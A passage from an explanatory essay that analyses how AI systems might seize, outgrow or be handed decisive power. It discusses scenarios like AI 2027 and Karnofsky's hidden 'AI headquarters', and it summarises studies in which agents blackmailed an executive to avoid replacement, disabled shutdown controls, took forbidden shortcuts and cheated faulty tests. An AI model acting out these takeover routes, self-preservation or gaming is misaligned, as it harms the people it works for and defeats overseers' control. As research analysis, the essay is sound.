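Part of the gap comes from their disagreement about whether robots mainly lack good brains or good bodies. Lee expects that once somebody builds a robot with all the abilities of a human, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra thinks millions might be enough. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost. So if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

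Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become good at learning unfamiliar jobs by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes.

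The American nuclear weapons program once lost the know-how to make a secret material called Fogbank. When the government needed to make it again in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost all of the workers who made it in the 1980s had left. Engineers eventually found that the process depended on an impurity that those workers hadn't known was important. This supports Lee's point that textbooks and even experts can miss something essential. But the engineers solved the problem by experimenting, and it took years, not decades. A chip factory would have a great many such problems at once, though a very capable AI system could work on many of them in parallel.

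Lee doubts that companies have enough reason to replace their last workers. He expects them to automate 95% to 99% of a job, often with a specialized machine, and pay a person to do the rest. This argument is strong because once one worker can do what used to take a hundred, replacing that worker saves little money. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a similar concern that custom automation might not be worthwhile for the many small suppliers. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could learn many minor jobs without a separate project for each one. Companies would also have more reason to replace their last workers if a labor shortage held back production. Cotra sees chip factories as a likely example, since demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC's output.

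Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds, including what robots can do and how many of them companies make. Lee said that a rapid increase in humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments have risen quickly in 2026, though few of the robots seem to have replaced workers. Cotra would like a map of the whole AI supply chain that shows which tasks still need people. This would be more useful than a count of robots, because a factory could automate most of its work without buying humanoids.

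### Thousands of people or tens of millions

Self-sufficiency is an extreme standard, and an AI system might run an economy long before meeting it if people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks that number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing everything else. Lee thinks thousands is far too low. He first put the number at tens of millions, but later said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

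They disagree mainly about tasks in awkward places. Workers climb poles to replace cables, crawl under buildings and repair equipment at remote mines. If a mine in Chile occasionally needs a human, someone has to be in Chile to do the work. Suppose an AI economy needs the work of 10 million people and robots can do 99.9% of it. The remaining work would take only 10,000 people if it were all in one place. But if it were spread over 50,000 sites that each needed one person present at all times, it would take about 210,000 people working 40-hour weeks, and most of them would spend most of their time waiting. Traveling repair crews or an economy with fewer products and sites would reduce that number.

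These workers would need support too. *School in the time of Covid* estimates that even a one-month American lockdown requires tens of millions of essential workers, including 3 million to supply food at a quarter of normal capacity. Most of these essential workers keep the general population alive, which an AI economy wouldn't have to do. The American food industry normally employs about 12 million people, or one for every 28 Americans. At that rate, feeding 210,000 workers would take only about 7,500 more, although farming on such a small scale would probably be less efficient.

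The number of people an AI system needs to keep running matters because it could find a few thousand helpers much more easily than tens of millions. Cotra worries that once this number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough. They would need the right skills and need to be in the right places, but a thousand experienced technicians might keep a few data centers running for years.

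### Microscopic machines

Cotra also considers a way AI could do without most of this industry. Very intelligent AI systems could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria can already reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If similar machines could also compute and build things, AI might no longer need chip factories or a worldwide network of mines.

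This route is much more speculative than the robot route. Bacteria don't run anything like a language model, and biologists still struggle to understand the simplest cells. In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes and didn't know what 149 of them did. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability, because nobody knows how quickly systems far smarter than people could invent new technology. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers have made excellent airplanes, but they haven't learned how to make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

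### What RAND found about extinction

A RAND team led by Michael Vermeer published a study of AI and human extinction in 2025. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for ways to prove it wrong. It asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. Vermeer summarized the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

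The team thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too spread out, and there are too few warheads to make all farmland unusable. The team considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. An AI system would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, but industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

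The team derived its four requirements from these cases: the goal, control of the physical systems, hidden human help and the ability to operate "without human maintainers" (study quoted in The Sociable). It concluded that somebody could plausibly create an AI system that met all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The last requirement is included because an AI system would have to kill any survivors of the initial disaster. This makes sense for a pandemic, where isolated survivors could rebuild. It is less clear for greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries, because a system that had released enough of them might not need to do anything more. A system without the goal of surviving might therefore cause extinction without being self-sufficient, but one with that goal would have to become self-sufficient before the last people it needed died.

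### Ruling people while depending on them

An AI system could rule people while still depending on them. Human rulers have always relied on their subjects for food, weapons and labor. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior officials administered some 300 million people in British India, with the help of many more Indian clerks, police and soldiers. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for essential physical work.

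People have some power over rulers who depend on their work. In the fall of 2000, thousands of miners at Kolubara, which supplied the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike to make President Slobodan Milošević accept that he had lost an election. He gave in about a week later, after huge protests in the capital. An AI ruler would seem even more vulnerable to such a strike, because it would stop running without electricity.

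However, people need the same electricity. National Geographic notes that in a blackout in Southern California, San Diego's sewage pumps backed up in less than 12 hours. If strikers shut down the whole grid, they would also cut off their own water supply and power to their families' hospitals, while an AI system with copies in several countries might lose only some of those copies. To stop the system, the strike would have to spread to every place where the system could run, and the system could reward workers who stayed on the job.

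An AI system could rule for a long time without being self-sufficient, but its influence would be decisive only if people couldn't organize to stop working for it. It would also have a reason to make their labor unnecessary. It could pay or force people to build robots and automated power plants, perhaps without telling them why. The workers would have the most bargaining power early on, before the machines could replace them.

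## How could economic and physical reach become decisive?

Economic and physical reach could become decisive influence in three main ways. AI systems could seize power by force. A country or company could use AI to grow until nobody else could resist it. Or people could hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. Reach alone is not decisive, because even a rich company with thousands of robots has to obey the police, and neighboring countries can constrain one that is full of factories.

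### Seizing power with a huge number of copies

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if they were very numerous and could do remote work as well as people do. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and their number might grow into the billions.

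Those figures were for about 2036. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the same division gives a much smaller population. But a company can use more hardware than it needed for one training run. Epoch AI also estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined power of about 15 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table assumes that chips achieve a third of that in practice.

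| Computing power | Human-level copies it could run |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumed training run, spread over a year | about 300 million |
| Grok 4's training run, spread over a year | about 160,000 |
| A tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 | about 5 million |
| All of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 | about 50 million |

Current AI can't do everything a remote worker can, so the lower rows show how many future systems could run on existing chips. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, it could run 300 million copies by the middle of 2028, though no single company would own all of it. The amount of computation each copy would need is very uncertain. Karnofsky's figure was a tenth of the central estimate in Ajeya Cotra's report, on which the calculation relied, and using that estimate would divide every number in the table by ten. On the other hand, a language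 model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step could produce about 500 word fragments a second with 10¹⁴ operations per second, far faster than anybody writes.

Most of the copies would run in a few large data centers, which people could disconnect or bomb. Karnofsky thinks the copies would therefore need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build weapons without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might rent it in their own names, for money or out of fear. The copies could also hide inside an AI company by making its servers look busy with ordinary work, or they could make a deal with a government. From their headquarters, they could develop weapons, break into military systems or have factories build robots that the copies could secretly access. Copies elsewhere would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, much as people do before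 a revolution.

Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could hide in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. Their need for electricity would make this harder. At the rates in the table, a million copies would need about 300,000 H100s. With cooling, these would draw around 420 megawatts, as much as 350,000 American homes. Newer chips might halve that, but somebody would still have to ask a utility for a very large connection. Ten thousand copies would need only about 4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. They would make a formidable hacking group or weapons laboratory, but they wouldn't outnumber an army. Copies hidden in an AI company's own data center would have enough electricity, but the company could switch them off.

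If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep each other in check, but Karnofsky argues that this depends on the systems' motives, because they could cooperate against people instead. Keeping AI on only a few computers might also fail, because an escaped system could rent the idle hardware and copy itself with little competition.

Even 50 million copies of an AI system, which could design weapons and break into computers, would need physical forces to hold a capital city against soldiers. The roughly 54,000 humanoid robots that companies have shipped since the start of 2025 couldn't do it. People who seize a state usually use forces it already has. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende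 only six months after his coalition had increased its vote to 44%. But the generals already commanded troops, and an AI system could stage such a coup only if soldiers accepted its orders or if it controlled the drones that had replaced them. In Chin's own model of a sudden takeover, the AI uses biological weapons and drones, but Chin took these steps from a work of fiction and notes that arguments for such a takeover rarely spell out the physical steps.

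This route seems most likely to fail while the copies have a headquarters but no force that could defend it. An AI system that already controlled a country's weapons could skip that stage.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Small groups have occasionally conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that such cases are precedents for an AI takeover, because a modest advantage in technology and cunning was enough.

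But the conquerors had much local help. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards besieged the Aztec capital alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, along with a large part of the population. The Spaniards hadn't planned this, and many of them were immune. An AI system couldn't count on a chance epidemic, but it could try to release a human disease deliberately, and it couldn't catch the disease itself.

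Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who had no comparable help from disease. With a fleet and little more than 1,000 men, he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and Portugal soon controlled much of the trade in the Indian Ocean. But a local privateer helped him take Goa, and the Portuguese held ports rather than the interior of India. Failed expeditions are also less famous. Of the roughly 300 men who marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, only four survived.

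These cases suggest that a newcomer can win by taking sides in other people's conflicts. They are much weaker evidence that a small force could beat a united opponent. The Tlaxcalans also had no way to read about what the Spaniards had done in the Caribbean, whereas governments have had years to read about AI takeover.

### The robot build-up in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One of its two endings is a takeover. In that ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds an AI system, Agent-5, whose hidden purpose is to gain power for the system that designed it. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It tells the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and a Chinese AI system makes the same argument in Beijing.

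Both countries then create special economic zones, where AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. Agent-5 directs human workers in the American zones through phones and glasses, and by the end of 2028 these zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries end the arms race by replacing both AI systems with a jointly designed one, which secretly serves the goals of the two it replaced. It keeps getting permission to expand, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

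In the AI 2027 scenario, robots play a surprisingly small part in how the AI, Agent-5, gains power. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, and the robot build-up starts after that. Agent-5 decides against an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. Until the final months, people mostly hand control to it because it gives good advice, and they then build the robots for it.

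Companies currently make about 5,000 humanoid robots a month, so reaching a million a month by the end of 2028 would require doubling production every three to four months. If the scenario means robots of all kinds, the increase is smaller, since factories installed about 50,000 industrial robots a month in 2025. Even that 20-fold rise in two or three years would be faster than the growth of American military aircraft production during the Second World War, from under 6,000 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944. The scenario assumes that superintelligent managers would make this speed possible.

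In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that their scenario shows roughly the outcome they thought most likely. They were not forecasting that all of it would happen on schedule, and their median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true.

Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also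 acknowledged a wrong prediction, since China does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026.

At 75% of the original pace, robot production would reach a million a month in the spring of 2030, and the takeover would come in the spring of 2032. But the evidence for that pace comes almost entirely from software and AI companies' revenue, so it is a weak basis for predicting how fast robot factories will grow or whether officials will trust an AI system's advice. The group also assumes in its forecasts that nobody slows AI development.

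### Outgrowing everyone else

Industrial output has often decided long wars. In 1944, American factories built about 96,000 military aircraft and Japanese factories about 28,000, so the United States could replace its losses much more easily. Binder expects automation to make industrial output matter even more in war, because neither the arms factories nor the armed forces would need many people. A small country with enough raw materials and robots could then field more firepower than a much larger one without them.

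If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier produces four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. But China accounts for about 28% of the world's manufacturing and the United States about 17%, so a two-year lead would give the United States about 2.4 times China's output, while the same lead would give China 6.6 times American output. The advantage would be smaller in the first years of automation. In Binder's model, energy production initially takes about four years to double, so a two-year lead would give a country at most 1.4 times its rival's energy.

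Once both countries are doubling every year, the ratio stays at four to one unless one of them reinvests more. Suppose the leader reinvests half its output and grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 per year, while the follower reinvests everything and grows at 0.8. The follower would erase a two-year lead in another two years. A government that can order people to consume less could build more factories, which is one reason to take seriously the possibility that authoritarian countries could lose the race to build very capable AI but win the industrial race that followed. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

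Producing four times as much also does not guarantee domination. The United States failed to defeat North Vietnam, which had a far smaller economy. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival could gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, and that this would be enough for military dominance. An ordinary economy growing 2.3% a year does take 30 years to double, but an economy that is larger only because it has more copies of the same factories has no better technology. It would have to spend its extra output on research to gain such a lead.

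The lead would be much more dangerous if other countries could not automate at all. A country that started with a quarter of the world's output and doubled its production every year, while output elsewhere stayed the same, would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about 19 months.

#### Nuclear deterrence, trade and theft

Nuclear weapons let a country with a smaller economy threaten unacceptable damage. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, this threat works only if the country's leaders are able and willing to retaliate, enough weapons survive a first strike, and retaliation hurts the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. A much larger industry could weaken the threat by producing more interceptors, shelters and submarine-hunting drones.

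Suppose a country fires 400 warheads, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its target, independently of the others. With four interceptors for each warhead, about three warheads get through. With eight, there is only about a 3% chance that any do. So cheap mass production of interceptors could in principle defeat a nuclear arsenal. But interceptors don't fail independently if one good decoy can fool them all. The attacker could also build more warheads or smuggle them in by truck, and the defender would be risking its cities on a defense that had never faced a real attack. These are good reasons for a human government to hold back. They might not deter an AI ruler that didn't care about cities, although it would presumably still want to protect its data centers.

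Dependence on trade also restrains the leader, at least early on. Building AI chips currently takes suppliers in many countries, and any of them could refuse to sell to a country they feared. This restraint weakens as automation spreads. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which countries supply their own goods, so they have less to lose from war. Their governments program fleets of drones to strike back automatically when an opponent crosses a line. Small incidents escalate until almost everyone is dead and no country is dominant.

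Rivals can also steal a leader's technology. The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted only four years, partly because Soviet spies obtained details of the design. AI models are easier to steal because a thief can copy them over a network, but a thief can't copy a factory that way. In *AI 2027*, China steals one of OpenBrain's models and still progresses only half as fast, mainly because it has fewer chips. Theft would therefore do more to close a gap in software than a gap in industry.

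#### An early attack

Rivals who saw the gap growing would have a reason to attack before it was too late. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also describes current projects as vulnerable to hacking and physical attack. A network of mines, power stations and robot factories would be hard to hide, and parts of it would take years to rebuild.

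Some American hawks wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one, even while it had an overwhelming nuclear advantage. A country falling behind a nuclear-armed leader would take a much greater risk by attacking. Sabotage it could deny, such as hacking a chip factory, seems more likely than bombing. Such sabotage might delay the leader by months, which would matter a great deal if output were doubling every year.

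This route is most likely to fail in the first few years, when the leader still needs imports and its extra output is small. A country that got through that period without a war or a successful rival would be in a very strong position.

#### Who would have won

A human government would be the winner if its members could still change the AI's instructions or shut it down, and if the factories and armed forces would then obey them. A government that used AI to plan production, command drones and report on both might not know whether it still had this control. In *AI 2027*, two governments believe they have negotiated a peace deal, but the real agreement is between their AI systems.

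A company could also win. Critch and Tsimerman describe another scenario in which robotics companies run their own mines and factories and can defend themselves. Governments can't agree on how to regulate them, employees become more loyal to their companies than to their countries, and the companies and governments go to war. No company is yet close to having a private army of robots, and building one would take years of visible construction, which would give governments time to respond.

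### Handing over control

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI systems could gain decisive influence without anyone having to win a war. Kulveit and colleagues start with why large institutions serve people, however imperfectly. People control them deliberately, through means such as voting and consumer choice. People also have influence because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs officials who come to work.

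AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people's work. If companies replace their staff with cheaper machines, the government collects less tax from wages and more from a few AI companies. It then has more reason to listen to those companies and less reason to educate people or avoid provoking a strike. AI systems also write more of what people read, which affects what voters want. Each change encourages the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy. People might still vote and shop, but their votes and spending would have less and less influence.

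Binder makes a similar argument about governments. Some rulers can ignore their people because their money comes from oil, and full automation could put every government in that position. This would be a large change in the United States, where income and payroll taxes on individuals supply about 84% of federal revenue.

The evidence on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that relying more on oil did not make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops needing its people's money, but Norway's government still needs workers, soldiers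 and police officers.

Similarly, the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after a campaign argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Being needed as soldiers helped 18-year-olds win the vote, but they kept it when the need declined and the government stopped drafting soldiers two years later.

#### Ownership, votes and loyal AI

People would at first own the machines that replaced them, and owners can dismiss managers. But most people own too little for this to help them much. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned stocks. Ownership could also shift toward companies run by AI systems. Suppose such companies hold 1% of the economy, pay nothing to people and grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything. If the rest of the economy reinvests half its output and grows at 0.4, those companies will hold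 half of the economy after about 11 and a half years. A government willing to tax them could prevent this.

Voters could demand such a tax. Politicians listen closely to retired people, who neither work nor serve in the army, because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that people without jobs would lose all influence. But retired people live in countries that depend on workers, and most of those workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves. Votes also matter only if officials and police carry out the result. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, politicians promise to approve whatever their AI advisers recommend, and voters like the results. Some countries later give robots the vote, and people become a minority of the electorate. No country has to let robots vote, and several American states have already passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

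AI systems that faithfully served their users might warn them that they were losing influence and help them organize. They could also help millions of people negotiate agreements too complicated to reach today. Such help is probably the strongest reason for optimism about the gradual route. But much of the loss of influence comes from competition between users. A factory owner's loyal AI would still recommend replacing the workers if a competitor had already done so. Rich users could also afford more AI, so loyalty to users would not make their influence equal.

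The gradual route gives people much more time to change course than a seizure would, and they could stop it at any stage by reversing enough of the earlier decisions. Chin compares the gradual route to the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion in stock market value. The crash took minutes, after automated trading had spread for years. This shows how people can become dependent on a system before it causes serious trouble, but the market recovered the same day, so the crash isn't evidence that people can't recover.

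### The leaders' dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

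Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without changing what they were building. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. But Mills reports that in those remarks Amodei also expected many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mills also reports that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

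Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but harder to maintain for thousands. A city that lets AI time its traffic lights has not changed its government. If it also lets AI plan bus routes, assess property taxes, assign police patrols and draft the budget, it has handed over, one task at a time, much of the work of governing. To take that work back, it would need people who still understand it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand finance or politics.

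Some people in the industry seem to doubt that anyone can prevent a handover of control to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this a "silent consensus" in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but saw no other option after superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that company leaders reject a handover but have no better plan, and that the only workable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

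Public statements are weak evidence of what these companies will do, because they all sell systems that take over more and more work. The private resignation that Ball and Teslo describe is more worrying, because people who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to keep the staff and skills they would need to reverse it.

### The routes and the chain of conditions

The table compares what each route needs at each link in the chain. The seizure column assumes that AI systems act on their own goals.

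| Condition | Seizure | Outgrowing rivals | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Copies escape their owners' control or already run weapons | A government or company grants it | Owners grant it because it pays |
| Skill | Human level at remote work, plus military planning | Enough to run mines, factories and construction | Enough to do most jobs more cheaply than people |
| Resources | Money and servers that nobody can shut down | A large industrial base and, at first, imports | Ordinary business supplies them |
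| Physical capacity | Weapons, captured drones or armed human allies | Millions of robots and the factories that make them | Human workers are enough at first |
| Independence from human upkeep | Can come later if people keep working for the AI | Unnecessary while the winner's own people cooperate | Unnecessary, but makes reversal harder |
| Route from resources to power | Defeating or paralyzing armed forces | Overcoming nuclear deterrence | Dependence that nobody can afford to end |
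| Motive or directing hand | AI systems that seek power and act together | A government or company that seeks dominance | None |
| Failure of those who would stop it | Nobody finds the headquarters in time | Rivals neither catch up nor attack early | People don't reverse the process while they can |
| Where it could most easily fail | After the copies have a headquarters but before they have an armed force | In the first few years, before the lead in output is large | At any stage while people still have votes and understand the systems |

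## Would AI systems use this reach against people, and could people stop them?

An AI system could control money, robots and thousands of workers and use them only to do its job. To seize power, it would also need a motive, and people would have to fail to stop it. A person could supply the motive by ordering the system to take over, and gradual disempowerment needs no motive. It is much less clear whether an AI system would seek power without anyone asking it to.

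### Why power helps with almost any goal

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its factory supplied with brackets for ten years. The agent can't order anything if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to get more money, which would pay for rush orders, and more computing power, which would let it plan further ahead. Agents with completely different jobs would have the same reasons. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that even a system that only calculated digits of pi would have reason to acquire resources and remove threats. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence in 2012. Many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same few intermediate goals, because those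 goals raise the chances of achieving almost any final goal.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021 for simple mathematical models of decision-making. In a small example, an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among nine others. If its ranking of the ten outcomes is random, its favorite is among the nine 90% of the time, so staying on is the better choice under most random goals.

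But developers don't pick a model's goals at random, and something useful isn't always worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Showing that they would be misaligned isn't enough, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. Thorstad thinks neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem meets this standard.

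Thorstad also doubts that a capable model would misunderstand its instructions badly enough to do great harm. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the problem but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do, since agents sometimes break rules they can explain.

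In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that they will, but thinks it may have little predictive value, because we often can't tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If so, the argument is weakest for today's agents, which have little to gain by disobeying, and strongest for a system that already runs factories and armed drones. Years of good behavior from weak systems would then be little evidence of how strong ones will behave.

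Training can make a model more or less likely to produce power-seeking reasoning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at several stages of training, using 76 prompts about matters such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. The share of answers with power-seeking reasoning rose from 25% to 38% when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. During later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the share peaked at 46% early on and ended at 12%. The peak is uncertain because the two AI models judging the answers agreed on only 55% of them at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The test also covered only what the model wrote, not what it did with real tools.

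### What agents have done in tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the agent could read and send company email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement.

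*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of the cause, concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name.

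Training the model on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well and improved behavior in a wider range of situations. These results suggest that at least some of the bad behavior came from a gap in training that developers can fill. However, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, it still misbehaved more often than later models in less familiar situations.

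Agents misbehave much less in ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, usually forbidden, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first, and the researchers saw no sign of a coherent plan against the user.

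Another worry is that a model may behave well only because it expects a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty, while OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished at any cost. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

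| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was mostly honest when it thought honesty would score well and mostly dishonest otherwise. Trying to get good grades doesn't necessarily mean a model is seeking power over people. However, nobody can say how this one would behave when it wasn't being graded, and Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case such a model might try to seize control of the grading. The public never used these versions, and safety training might have changed the result.

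Bad behavior can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and only a forbidden trick could pass it. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, but 94% of those in teams did so after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it could see an accepted cheat.

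### What the tests can't show

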